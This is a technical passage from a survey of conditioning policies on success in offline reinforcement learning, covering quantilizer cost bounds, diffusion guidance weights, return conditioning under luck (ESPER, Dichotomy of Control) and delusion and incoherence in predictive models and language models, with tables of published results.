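|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent | w = 1 | w = 2 | 1 / (average success rate)^w times, for w ≥ 1 |
| Best-of-n | n = 4 | n = 10 | n times |
| Quantilizer | q = 0.33 | q = 0.22 | 1/q times |

The last column matters for harms that the success estimate leaves out. Because a quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely, its expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the behavior policy:

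E_quantilizer[cost] ≤ E_β[cost] / q

A quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the average cost of the recorded behavior. This holds for any cost that is never negative, even if nobody measures it or the ranking is wrong. If recorded trips cause an average of €1 in damage, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 causes at most €10 on average. The bound is useful only if the recorded behavior is fairly safe, and it weakens when a policy quantilizes one step at a time. Ten successive choices with q = 0.5 can multiply the expected cost by up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, whereas choosing a whole ten-step plan with q = 0.5 can at most double it.

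With an average success rate of 20%, conditioning can make an action at most 5 times as likely at a weight of 1, 25 times at 2 and 125 times at 3. At high weights, this limit offers almost no protection. Suppose one trip in a million uses a shortcut with an estimated success rate of 100%. The policy still takes the shortcut very rarely at a weight of 3, but takes it more than half the time at a weight of 24. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would take it at most once in 100,000 trips. This difference matters because the success estimate for such a rare action is based on very little data.

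### Changing the weight after training

We can calculate π_w directly for a courier choosing between two roads, but a robot arm has infinitely many possible actions. Classifier-free guidance handles this case, and its guidance weight serves as the exponent.

CFGRL, the method in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, applies classifier-free guidance to a network that generates single actions. One training run is enough to try any guidance weight. The older method of advantage-weighted regression multiplies each example's training loss by exp(advantage / c), so each new value of c requires retraining. These multipliers are also uneven, so a few examples can dominate the training updates.

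The simplest version of CFGRL conditions on a goal and needs no value function. The table compares a weight of 1, which is ordinary goal-conditioned cloning, with a weight of 3.

| Task | Success at weight 1 | Success at weight 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a point through a giant maze | 4% | 30% |
| Walking a humanoid through a medium maze | 8% | 19% |
| Moving one cube, from camera images | 13% | 37% |
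| Moving two cubes, from camera images | 10% | 7% |
| Moving a point through a maze with random teleporters | 46% | 41% |
| Solving a 4×4 button puzzle | 0% | 0% |

The higher weight raised the average success rate on 17 of the 24 tasks, made no difference on four and lowered it on three. Many of the changes were only a few points, within the variation between training runs.

The largest gains may also be hard to reproduce. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, reran the released code and got 3.4% in the giant maze instead of 30%. They give no reason for the difference. Guidance did help their own method, which generates intermediate goals. Raising the guidance weight from 1 to 3 increased its success rate in the same maze from 11.0% to 43.4%. The method also solved the 4×4 puzzle 27.6% of the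 time, so the data for that task contain enough information to make progress.

Another version of CFGRL uses a separately trained value function to label each recorded action 1 if its estimated advantage is at least zero and 0 otherwise, then conditions on the label 1. With the weight tuned for each task, it had or tied for the highest average on 13 of 17 tasks.

Varying the weight improved performance here, although in theory it should have had no effect. The label is a fixed function of the state and action, so the probability that it equals 1 is always either zero or one. Raising either number to a positive power leaves it unchanged, so every positive weight should give the same policy.

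### Why guidance only approximates the formula

A likely reason is that guided sampling doesn't draw from π_w exactly. At each denoising step, a diffusion model has only a noisy action, which could have come from several clean actions. Guidance averages the success probabilities of those clean actions and raises the average to the power w. Exact sampling would require raising each probability to the power w before averaging.

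The two calculations agree at a weight of 1 but not at higher weights. Suppose a noisy action is equally likely to come from a clean action labeled 1 or one labeled 0. The average label is 0.5, and guidance with a weight of 3 cubes it to get 0.125. The correct calculation cubes the labels before averaging them and gives 0.5, four times as much. Guidance therefore steers samples away from the boundary between good and bad actions, toward regions where nearly all actions are good. That could help when the value estimates are unreliable near the boundary.

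Azangulov, Potaptchik and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Diffusion Guidance via Stochastic Optimal Control*, also point out that guided samples don't follow the ideal product, contrary to a common belief. They prove that guidance with perfect networks can't generate anything outside the range of the conditioned data, provided the data and the weight are bounded. The proof doesn't cover trained networks. Strong guidance can push their samples into regions with little data, where their predictions are poor, and later steps build on those errors.

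Some methods reduce the problem. Azangulov and colleagues describe a method by Skreta and colleagues that samples from the ideal product by running many samples together and correcting their proportions. Azangulov and colleagues' own method learns a weight that can change with the noise level and the current sample, with a KL penalty to keep the result close to ordinary conditional samples.

### What happens at high weights

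Zhang and colleagues measured the damage from excessive guidance. Their diffusion model proposes a subgoal, which is a state to reach 20 or 25 steps later, and a separate policy tries to reach it. They kept both networks fixed and changed only the guidance weight. In the table, distance from data is the average distance from a subgoal to the nearest recorded state, with each coordinate divided by its standard deviation. A subgoal is valid if the environment allows that state.

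| Task | Weight | Task success | Valid and reached | Valid subgoals | Distance from data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, giant maze | 1 | 46.0% | 68.8% | 100.0% | 1.6 |
| | 3 | 69.2% | 62.1% | 100.0% | 1.7 |
| | 5 | 56.4% | 51.6% | 98.8% | 1.8 |
| | 10 | 27.0% | 40.6% | 96.9% | 2.1 |
| Robot arm, several household objects | 1 | 35.6% | 92.4% | 98.0% | 1.8 |
| | 3 | 50.4% | 90.7% | 96.5% | 2.0 |
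| | 5 | 62.6% | 86.6% | 94.5% | 2.4 |
| | 10 | 35.2% | 45.3% | 84.4% | 3.7 |

The robots reached fewer subgoals with each increase in guidance weight, even while task success was rising. Moderate guidance evidently produced subgoals that were harder to reach but led more directly to the final goal. At a weight of 10, the subgoals were farthest from the data and least often valid, and the robots reached fewer than half of them. Task success in the maze fell well below its level at a weight of 1, while the robot arm's success fell back to about its level at that weight.

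In the maze, almost all the subgoals were still valid at a weight of 10, and they were only modestly farther from the data. A check for impossible states would have missed most of the problem, which was that the robot couldn't reach the subgoals in time.

The best weight also depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues tried several values on representative tasks and chose 1.5 for humanoid robots, 3 for most other navigation tasks and 5 for robot arms. CFGRL's results generally improved as the weight increased, but sometimes declined past a certain point. Because the weight can be changed without retraining, trying several values in a simulator takes little effort, but testing each one on a physical robot still requires real attempts.

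Strong guidance can also reduce the variety of samples. *Variational Optimal Control for Diffusion Guidance* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on a two-dimensional distribution shaped like a branching tree. A guidance weight of 4 removed stray points but also shrank the branches and lost some of the outer ones.

### A stricter label instead of a higher weight

A user can also apply more pressure by making the definition of success stricter. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, did this with a large vision-language-action model at the robotics company Physical Intelligence. Their method, RECAP, improves a robot's policy in rounds:

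1. Run the robot on the task and have people label each attempt as a success or failure. An operator can take over to correct mistakes.
2. Train a value function on all the attempts so far. It predicts the number of steps left until success, as a negative number, and gives failed attempts a very low value.
3. Estimate each action's advantage from the change in value over the next 50 steps. If the predicted time left falls from 400 steps to 320 in that period, the robot has saved 30 steps more than expected, so the advantage is +30.
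4. Add the text "Advantage: positive" to the model's input if the advantage exceeds a threshold, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. Human corrections always count as positive.
5. Train the model to predict the recorded actions, leaving out the label 30% of the time. When the robot acts, the input says "Advantage: positive".

The threshold determines how selective the label is. Amin and colleagues usually set it so that about 40% of the actions in the robot's attempts counted as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, they lowered the share to about 10%, because their starting policy was reliable but slow. Conditioning on the positive label then resembles using a quantilizer with q = 0.4 or 0.1. The match is loose, since the threshold applies to a whole task and the share of positive actions varies from state to state.

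Unlike a guidance weight, the threshold has to be set before training. But it affects all of the model's action predictions, while guidance affects only those the model generates by removing noise. Amin and colleagues found that high guidance weights pushed actions to the edge of the learned range and could make the robot move too aggressively. They mainly relied on the threshold with an ordinary guidance weight of 1, and raised the weight to between 1.5 and 2.5 where it helped.

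Training on the robot's own experience more than doubled *throughput*, the number of successful completions per hour, and roughly halved the failure rate on making espresso and folding varied laundry, compared with a model fine-tuned only on demonstrations. Final success rates were above 90% on every task except varied laundry. On T-shirts and shorts, throughput rose by about 50% over two rounds of 300 attempts each, without any human corrections. On box assembly, throughput fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second. In another test, two rounds of 600 attempts nearly eliminated the mistake of folding a shirt with its collar facing down, and the policy succeeded 97% of the time.

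With the same data, advantage-weighted regression and PPO had much lower throughput than RECAP on T-shirts and shorts. Both alternatives also use the advantages, so this comparison doesn't show how much adding a label helps when the data stay the same. *RePO-VLA* (Liufu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested that with a related method, which gives the model a number for how well each part of an attempt was going. On towel folding, a model trained with the number succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 20% for a model trained on the same data without it, whether or not someone disturbed the robot.

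One trained model folded the towel in 22 of 30 attempts with the number set to its highest value and in 14 of 30 with the lowest. The setting affected the model's behavior, but the model still succeeded almost half the time when conditioned on the worst behavior in its data.

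## When high returns are partly luck

A policy that imitates successful attempts "cannot re-create the luck" behind them, as Russo puts it. For example, a courier's record shift may owe as much to green lights and empty roads as to good driving. The log records only that certain actions came before a high return. If a user asks a model trained on the log for that return again, the model repeats the actions, but the lights are as likely to be red as on any other day.

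### Preferring the gamble

Brandfonbrener and colleagues use a single choice between two actions to illustrate the problem. Action 1 always gives a reward of 0.9. Action 2 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so its average reward is 0.1. The behavior policy takes each action half the time.

Only action 2 ever produces the highest recorded return, 1, so a model conditioned on that return always takes action 2. It earns 0.1 on average, compared with 0.9 for action 1 and 0.5 for the behavior policy. More data would not help, because the model is already correct in predicting that attempts that earned 1 used action 2.

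This doesn't contradict Russo's proof about conditioning on success, since the probability of a return of exactly 1 does rise, from 5% to 10%. But that probability is a poor proxy for the average return. Russo warns that when developers count any return above a threshold as a success, a stricter threshold can change the policy more, but toward a goal that differs from the real one.

Cloning only the best attempts has the same weakness, and being more selective can make it worse. In this example, the top 5% of attempts are all lucky gambles, so a clone of them earns 0.1. The top 10% are half gambles and half safe choices, and a clone earns 0.5. The top 55% include every safe choice, and a clone earns 0.83.

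Asking for 0.9 would solve the problem here, but in a second example no target does. Action 1 now pays 1 with probability 0.9, and action 2 pays 1 with probability 0.1. Both otherwise pay nothing. The behavior policy takes the better action only 10% of the time, so 1,000 attempts look like this:

| Action | Attempts | Paid 1 | Paid 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Action 2 | 900 | 90 | 810 |

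A target of 1 makes the model take each action half the time, for an average return of 0.5. That is better than the behavior policy's 0.18 but 0.4 below the best policy's 0.9. A target of 0, the only other return in the data, does worse because it makes the model take action 2 almost always. Conditioning on 1 falls short because the worse action is so common in the data that it wins by luck as many times as the better action wins. This can't happen in a deterministic task, where an action that doesn't lead to the target never appears among the attempts that reached it.

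### How much randomness is tolerable

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage. For a task with H steps and rewards between 0 and 1,

**target return − achieved return ≤ ε(1/α + 2)H²,**

where both returns are averages over starting states. The result has three conditions. The first is near determinism: each action in each state has a usual reward and next state, and the probability of anything else is at most ε. The starting state itself can be random. The second is return coverage: from every starting state, the behavior policy earns exactly the target return with probability at least α. The third is a consistent target, which falls by the amount of each reward received.

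In a nearly deterministic environment, the probability of at least one unusual event over H steps is at most εH. Such an event can lower the return by at most H points, which accounts for one εH² in the bound. The rest of the bound comes from action sequences that reached the target only through luck. Return coverage matters because conditioning divides by the probability of the target, so if the target is rare, a few lucky attempts can make up a large share of the attempts that match it. The consistent target makes the model's successive choices fit together, since each one aims for the part of the original target not yet earned.

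Suppose a task has ten steps and ε is 0.0001. If one in ten recorded attempts reached the target, the shortfall is at most 0.0001 × 12 × 100 = 0.12 points. If only one in a thousand did, the bound is about 10 points, which is uninformative because 10 is the maximum possible score for the task.

A nearly deterministic environment is therefore not enough. Suppose that in the first example action 2 succeeds once in a million tries and action 1 gives a reward of 0.999999. Then ε is one in a million, but α is half of that, so ε/α is still 2, and the model still chooses action 2 every time. The target return must be much more common than flukes. If there is no randomness and the target is the best achievable return from each starting state, conditioning finds the best policy, provided that return occurs in the data.

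Good benchmark scores are weak evidence that a method avoids this problem. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) point out in *You Can't Count on Luck* that the usual simulated robots and Atari games are deterministic or nearly so, and that a policy can do well in them by repeating action sequences that worked before. Driving and conversation, by contrast, involve other people, whose behavior is partly unpredictable, and things that the model can't observe. (If the recorded driver could observe them, that causes a separate error.) Russo notes that writing text without interruption is deterministic in the relevant sense, because choosing a word always adds that word to the text.

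Luck also causes problems when a method trains repeatedly on its own relabeled attempts, as upside-down reinforcement learning does. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (2025) analyzes upside-down reinforcement learning together with online decision transformers, which also learn from their own attempts.

### Conditioning changes the odds too

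A more general explanation comes from *control as inference*, which treats choosing actions as a probability problem. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) adds a yes-or-no variable to each step for whether the step is "optimal", with the probability of "yes" proportional to exp(reward). The policy is then the distribution over actions given that every step was optimal. The resulting distribution over trajectories has the same form as the one Diffuser uses for planning.

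In a deterministic task, this only favors actions that lead to high rewards. In a random one, it also favors high-reward *results* of each action, as if they were more likely than they are. The difference appears in the value of an action. Let r be the immediate reward, V the value of the next state, and E the average over the states that might follow:

- Exact conditioning: Q = r + log E[exp(V)]
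- With the true odds: Q = r + E[V]

In the first formula, one excellent result can outweigh many bad ones. Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 5, while a risky one gives 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. The risky action's average reward is 1, but the first formula gives it a value of 7.7. Each action's probability is proportional to exp(Q), so the policy chooses the risky action 94% of the time. In trajectories generated by the conditioned distribution, the risky action gives 10 in 99.96% of the cases where it is chosen.

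Levine interprets this as an unrealistic assumption that the policy can change the odds, with a penalty that depends on how far the assumed odds are from the real ones. Here the jackpot is 10, and the penalty for assuming that a one-in-ten event will happen is log 10, or 2.3. Subtracting the penalty leaves 7.7.

The correction uses *variational inference*, which approximates a complicated distribution with the closest member of a simpler family. Levine restricts the family to distributions over trajectories that keep the true starting states and dynamics, so only the policy can vary. This gives the second formula, under which the safe action has a value of 5 and the risky one a value of 1, so the policy chooses the risky action 1.8% of the time. The policy maximizes expected reward plus a bonus for varying its actions.

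The corrected method needs dynamic programming, so it is no longer plain conditioning. Two other remedies keep a decision transformer's supervised training but change what the model conditions on.

### ESPER: conditioning on an average

Paster and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, a conditioned model can reliably achieve an outcome exactly when knowing that outcome does not change the probability of the next state, given everything that has happened so far. A gambler's choice of bet meets this condition, but the gambler's winnings do not, because they reveal how the dice fell.

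Their method, ESPER, replaces each recorded return with an average over similar behavior:

1. A network sorts the recorded attempts into clusters. Its training rewards clusters that help a second network predict the actions, and penalizes clusters that help a third network predict the next state. The clusters should then reflect what the policy did, without reflecting its luck.
2. Another network estimates the average return in each cluster.
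3. A decision transformer trains on the original states and actions, with these averages in place of the returns.

For a courier, shifts with the same route choices would go into one cluster, even if the courier hit more red lights on some of them. A lucky shift with 48 deliveries might get the label 41, the average for its cluster.

Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on three tasks with random outcomes. The first is a choice among two gambles and a safe action that always gives a return of 1. One of the gambles gives a return of 1 with probability 1/2, but its average return is −2.5. The data contain each action equally often, so a model conditioned on a return of 1 takes this gamble a third of the time. The model's average return is −2.5 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = −0.17, although always taking the safe action would give 1.

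The second task is Connect Four against an opponent that plays perfectly, except that it leaves the rightmost column unblocked 20% of the time. Half the training games come from a nearly perfect player. The rest come from a player that keeps dropping pieces in the rightmost column, which wins only if the opponent fails to block. Both players win some games, but only the nearly perfect one wins reliably. The third task is a shortened version of the puzzle game 2048, in which new tiles appear at random. The table gives each method's best average return over three training runs, where 1 is the maximum.

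| Task | Decision transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

In Connect Four, a smaller network without attention scored 0.24 when conditioned on returns, but 0.99 with ESPER's averages. On 2048, training on all five million steps instead of 5% of them did not improve return conditioning, but it brought ESPER's results closer to the requested returns. When Paster and colleagues varied ESPER's settings on the gambling task, the policies did worse if their clusters helped to predict chance events, which directly supports the explanation.

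ESPER loses little when luck plays no part, because each attempt can then have its own cluster and keep its original return. It averages 64.2 on the nine locomotion datasets, compared with 62.7 for the decision transformer in the same experiments.

The method depends on a good model of how the environment responds to actions. Without one, the clustering network can't identify which differences are due to chance. Training two networks against each other is also sensitive to settings, and different runs can produce different clusters.

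### Dichotomy of Control: choosing a kind of behavior

Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, point out another weakness of ESPER. Two routes can have the same average return, and a model conditioned on that average may mix them, taking some turns from one and some from the other. They also note that ESPER doesn't account for randomness in the rewards themselves.

Their method conditions on a learned code z, a list of numbers that summarizes the rest of an attempt. The code can contain information about future actions but not about chance outcomes. Training enforces this by penalizing *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one quantity helps predict another. Once the history and the current action are known, z should not improve predictions of the next reward or state.

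An older approach limits *all* the information in the code about the future. A strict limit leaves too little information to distinguish good behavior from bad, while a loose one allows information about luck into the code. Yang and colleagues avoid this trade-off by penalizing only the information about luck.

To use the model, a program samples many codes, estimates each one's average return, and gives the policy the code with the highest estimate. In the second example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, a code can indicate which action comes next but not whether that action will be rewarded. The codes for the two actions have average returns of 0.9 and 0.1, so the program picks the code for the better action, and the policy always takes that action.

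Yang and colleagues tested this example with 1,000 recorded choices and several values for the odds. Their method came close to the best possible return in every case, while policies trained by return conditioning or by cloning the successful attempts took each action half the time. They also proved that the estimated return for a code equals the return the policy will achieve. The proof assumes that training is exact, that no information about chance remains in the code, and that the recorded odds match the real ones.

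A harder test used FrozenLake, a game in which the player crosses a small grid and sometimes slips sideways. The data consisted of 100 attempts by a trained policy, with some of its actions replaced by random ones. With 30% random actions, the new method and the decision transformer performed about equally well. With 50%, the new method did better at every level of slipperiness. With 70%, the decision transformer was hardly better than ordinary cloning, while the new method learned reasonable policies. On simulated robots with added noise, the new method also generally beat the decision transformer, and the gains were clearer on harder tasks such as controlling a humanoid.

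Yang and colleagues also found a counterexample to an early version of ESPER's theorem, which covered policies that see only the current state. In the counterexample, the policy chooses left or right twice, and one cluster contains "left, left" and "right, right". A policy without memory goes each way half the time at both steps, so it sometimes goes left and then right, which never happens in that cluster. Paster and colleagues corrected the theorem to require a policy that remembers the whole history, but they report that policies without memory work well in practice.

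Both remedies reintroduce a form of value function, because they estimate the average result of a way of behaving. They need enough similar attempts to average over. If only one courier ever tried a certain route, on a day with empty roads, that route's average is a single lucky return. Picking the highest of many estimates favors such errors, as it does in Q-learning. Unlike Q-learning, neither method computes values step by step, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs still has trouble combining the good parts of different attempts.

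## Why predicting an agent's actions differs from choosing them

A recorded action is evidence about the person who took it. If a courier leaves the main road for no visible reason, the courier may have heard about an accident on the radio, and a model predicting the rest of the shift should account for that possibility. But if the model chooses the same turn itself, the turn isn't evidence of an accident, because the model has no radio.

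Training on records doesn't teach a model the difference between predicting an action and choosing one, because people took every action in the records. When the model acts, its own choices enter its input in the same format as recorded ones, and it makes the same inferences from them. It may then act as if it had information that only the recorded people had. It may also choose actions as if its later choices will be as poor as the recorded ones. A larger model or more records of the same kind would fix neither problem, because both affect even a perfect predictor.

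### Acting on knowledge that the records leave out

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a stock trader who knows from a private source whether a stock is about to rise or fall. The trader buys before every rise and sells before every fall, so always makes a profit. The records contain the trades and profits but not the private information.

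Suppose rises and falls are equally common. A model trained on the trader's records gives buying and selling a probability of 50% each, and predicts a profit with certainty after either. Both predictions are right for the trader. But when the model itself trades, it chooses at random and makes a profit only half the time, while still predicting a profit every time. Conditioning the model on making a profit doesn't help, because every recorded trade made one.

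Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this error *auto-suggestive delusion* and trace it to one factor in Bayes' rule. Let θ be the hidden information, a an action and o the observation that follows it. After somebody else's action, the right update is

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a).

After the model's own action, the middle factor has to go:

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a).

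The notation do(a) comes from causal inference and marks an *intervention*, which means setting a regardless of its usual causes. The model chose a without access to θ, so only the result of the action carries information about θ.

Ortega and colleagues illustrate the difference with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows which is best plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A model of this expert starts by giving each machine a 20% probability of being the best. Suppose it plays machine 3 and wins nothing. If it treats its own choice as evidence, the probability that machine 3 is best rises to 33%, because the expert usually plays the best machine. If it treats the choice as an intervention, the probability falls to 8%.

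The error can also reinforce itself. Playing machine 3 multiplies its odds against any other machine by six, while losing divides them by only three, so the model becomes more confident in machine 3 even if it loses every time. In three simulated runs of 20 plays, the model that treated its actions as evidence settled on a wrong machine twice. The model that treated them as interventions was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three runs.

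A target return can cause the same error. If drivers delivered 48 parcels only on days when they knew the roads were empty, a target of 48 makes the model drive as if the roads were empty, even though the user chose that number without knowing anything about the traffic.

The problem is small when the observations reveal the hidden information. If the records include the trader's private source and the model can consult it too, the two formulas give the same answer. Otherwise, the model needs a different kind of training. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model choose an action, adding that action to its history, and then asking an expert who knows the hidden information what they would have done. The loss depends on the probability the model gave the expert's action. This resembles DAgger, an older method in which an expert corrects a learner in situations created by the learner's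 own mistakes. DAgger becomes less useful as the learner's predictions improve, but delusion remains even when those predictions are perfect.

A fixed dataset can't supply these corrections. If the model's action differs from the recorded one, the log doesn't show what would have happened next. Another log that begins with the model's action may have been recorded on a day when the hidden information was different. Ortega and colleagues left the offline case as an open problem. An expert with extra information can also be hard to learn from. *Better than Your Teacher* (2024) uses such an expert to train language-model agents and has to limit how far its advice depends on facts the learner can't see.

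### Expecting to play like the recorded players

The second error, *predictor-policy incoherence*, can occur even when nothing about the environment is hidden. Douglas and colleagues illustrate it with a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Choosing three diamonds always gives a reward of 1. Any sequence that starts with a heart gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, whatever the later choices are. Every other sequence gives no reward, so the best strategy is to choose three diamonds.

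Suppose the recorded players choose at random. Those who start with a diamond have only a one-in-four chance of choosing two more. In 800 games, the expected counts are:

| First card | Games | Paid 1 | Share of paid games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 400 | 100 | 1/3 |
| Heart | 400 | 200 | 2/3 |

A model conditioned on a payoff of 1 therefore starts with a diamond only a third of the time. After a first diamond, it always chooses two more, because every recorded player who won from there did so. Its success rate is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. That is better than the random players' 3/8, but always starting with a diamond would raise the rate to 1.

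The model rates the first card by how well the recorded players did after it, but it should rate the card by how well the model itself will do. The same flaw appeared in the example of the two depot gates. Douglas and colleagues describe the resulting policies as too conservative because these policies avoid strategies that need several good moves in a row.

### Retraining on the model's own attempts

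Both errors shrink if the model acts in the real environment and then trains on what happened. In new records of the model's own trades, buying leads to a profit half the time, because the model chose without the private information. A model that fits those records predicts a 50% chance of profit. This removes the delusion, but the model still can't predict which stocks will rise. The results have to come from the environment. Ortega and colleagues warn that training a language model on its own text without such results confirms its existing delusions.

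Retraining also removes incoherence, because the later moves in the new records are the model's own. Douglas and colleagues prove that alternating between conditioning on success and collecting attempts with the resulting policy converges to an optimal policy. The theorem assumes a finite number of steps, states and actions, a fixed starting state, and exact conditioning in every round. The initial policy must give every action some probability in every state, because an action that is never taken can't appear in the records. Success must also be the same yes-or-no event in every round, with a probability that depends only on the last state and action.

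The proof works backward from the last step. Each round multiplies the odds between two actions at that step by the ratio of their success rates, so the probability of the worse actions shrinks toward zero. Play after the second-to-last step is then nearly perfect, which makes the success rates at that step accurate too, and the same argument continues back to the first step.

In the card game, retraining has the opposite effect from raising the chance of success to a higher power, the method that guidance approximates:

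| n | Diamond first, n rounds of retraining | Success rate | Diamond first, exponent n | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 67% | 33% | 67% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 20% | 60% |
| 3 | 67% | 83% | 11% | 56% |
| 4 | 80% | 90% | 6% | 53% |

Karwowski and Douglas (2025), in *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, explain when the two match. In deterministic environments, n rounds of retraining are equivalent to raising each *complete* action sequence's chance of success to the power n, and only then averaging over the recorded players' later choices. Three diamonds succeed with probability 1, which stays at 1 when raised to any power, while the heart's 1/2 shrinks as n grows. The exponent in the table instead applies to the average success rate after a first diamond, which is only 1/4.

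Karwowski and Douglas also prove that the return never falls from one round to the next, which matches Russo's result for a single round. These proofs are consistent with the finding by Štrupl and colleagues that relabeling can prevent convergence, because they concern one fixed success event, where each round builds on the policy from the previous round. When the commands change, each round instead starts from the average of the policies for all commands. In the two-state example that average stays at 50–50, so the improvements never accumulate.

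In *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, the same group (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) had already proved convergence for a method with a fixed objective, which weights each recorded action by the return that followed it. The method converges to the best policy, even in random environments, if all rewards are positive and the new policy fits the weighted data exactly. Adding a constant to the rewards to make them positive doesn't change which policy is best, but an exponential transformation can.

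Changing commands should also cause only a small loss when a task is nearly deterministic. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* proves that the learned policies and their success rates change continuously as an environment departs from determinism, both after a few rounds and in the limit.

### Two small experiments

Douglas and colleagues tested delusion with a simulated padlock that has 15 switches. Each move flips one switch, and the lock opens when all of them match a secret code. Ten digits of the code were the same in every game, and the other five were random. The recorded experts knew the whole code, so they never had to search for it.

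A small transformer trained on these games could learn the ten fixed digits but not the other five. It did learn that the lock opened after an expert had flipped the last switches. In a simpler version with three unknown digits, a model that flipped those three switches one after another predicted success with almost 100% probability, although it had tried only four of the eight combinations.

The delusion measure is the KL divergence between the model's predictions of success and the correct probabilities. Training the model on its own games, with failures labeled as failures, reduced the divergence from 1.39 to 0.18. A model that is certain of success when the correct probability is one in four has a divergence of 1.39. The share of locks opened rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, so retraining mainly corrected the predictions. The expert games were still valuable, since a model trained only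 on random play opened 0.05% of the locks.

In the other experiment, Douglas and colleagues trained a model in the style of a decision transformer on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, conditioned it on winning, and had it play against random moves. They then trained it twice on 10,000 of its own games. A win scores 1 and a draw 0.5, and the results are averages over four repetitions.

| Model conditioned on winning | Score moving first | Score moving second | Measured incoherence, moving first |
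|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.71 | 0.62 | 4.48 |
| After one round | 0.82 | 0.68 | 4.05 |
| After two rounds | 0.83 | 0.68 | 4.63 |

The scores rose as the theory predicts, even when the model moved second, which it never did in the retraining games. Incoherence, measured as the KL divergence between the model's play with and without conditioning on winning, fell and then rose again. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees only that incoherence disappears in the limit. But it means the experiment doesn't directly show that lower incoherence caused the better scores. Extra training on games against this opponent could have helped in other ways.

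Karwowski and Douglas later redefined incoherence as the gap between a policy and the one that would follow from its own future success rates. They calculated this gap exactly over four rounds of retraining in 140 small random environments. Within each environment, the rise in returns closely tracked the fall in incoherence, with an average correlation of 0.98. They suggest repeating the test with decision transformers trained on a game such as chess.

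Tests this small are useful because the correct probabilities are known, so a wrong prediction can't be due to missing data. They can show that the errors occur in trained networks and that retraining changes them, but not how much either error matters in a large model with varied data.

### Evidence from language models

A language model's own words are also actions. Douglas and colleagues imagine a model that can't identify the author of a research paper and outputs "Maxwell" as a guess. The name then becomes part of the model's input. In human writing, a confidently stated name is good evidence of who the author is, so the model may continue as if Maxwell wrote the paper.

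This could explain why a model sticks to an invented fact, but not why it guessed in the first place. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a compatible explanation, that models guess because true statements are statistically hard to tell from false ones and because tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested how a model's apparent past mistakes affect its later answers. The model had to look up numbers in a list and keep a running total. They replaced its earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy on the 100th turn. More errors in the history led to more new errors, even in models with over 200 billion parameters. A predictor should behave this way, since a transcript full of mistakes probably comes from somebody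 who makes mistakes.

Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering were unaffected. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training makes models aim for success instead of continuing the pattern. But the input also excluded the reasoning from earlier turns, which may have made each turn more independent. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) similarly reports that inserting errors into a model's reasoning substantially lowered the accuracy of every model tested except R1, a reasoning model from DeepSeek.

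But reasoning doesn't always protect a model. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two incorrect solutions to a problem and told them to check these before writing their own. On one set of competition problems, a single wrong solution lowered the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, from 52% to 18%. GPT-5's accuracy barely changed on those problems but fell from 91% to 85% on another set. Accuracy usually fell even when the prompt labeled the solution as wrong. Delusion can't easily explain that result, because the model had no reason to treat the solution as evidence of the right answer. The new solutions also resembled the wrong ones in structure, which suggests the models were partly copying them.

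Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) report the closest match to delusion in *Seeing Isn't Believing*. They studied agents doing simulated household tasks through text, and selected 100 cases in which an agent ignored what it had just observed. At three points in each case, they asked the model a yes-or-no question about the relevant fact, such as whether the agent had found a knife, and compared its scores for "yes" and "no". Before the agent acted, the scores were close to neutral. After it acted, but before it saw the result, they strongly favored the wrong answer. Seeing the result moved the scores only slightly toward the right answer.

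This happened in agents trained on demonstrations and in agents trained with reinforcement learning, so practice in the environment had not removed the error completely. Because Wang and colleagues selected failures, the study doesn't show how common the error is. The agents may also have simply learned which results usually follow their actions, without inferring any hidden information. They succeeded more often when they were made to predict each result, compare it with the observation and write down an updated description of the situation. For one agent trained with reinforcement learning, the success rate on unfamiliar household tasks rose from 71% to 79%.

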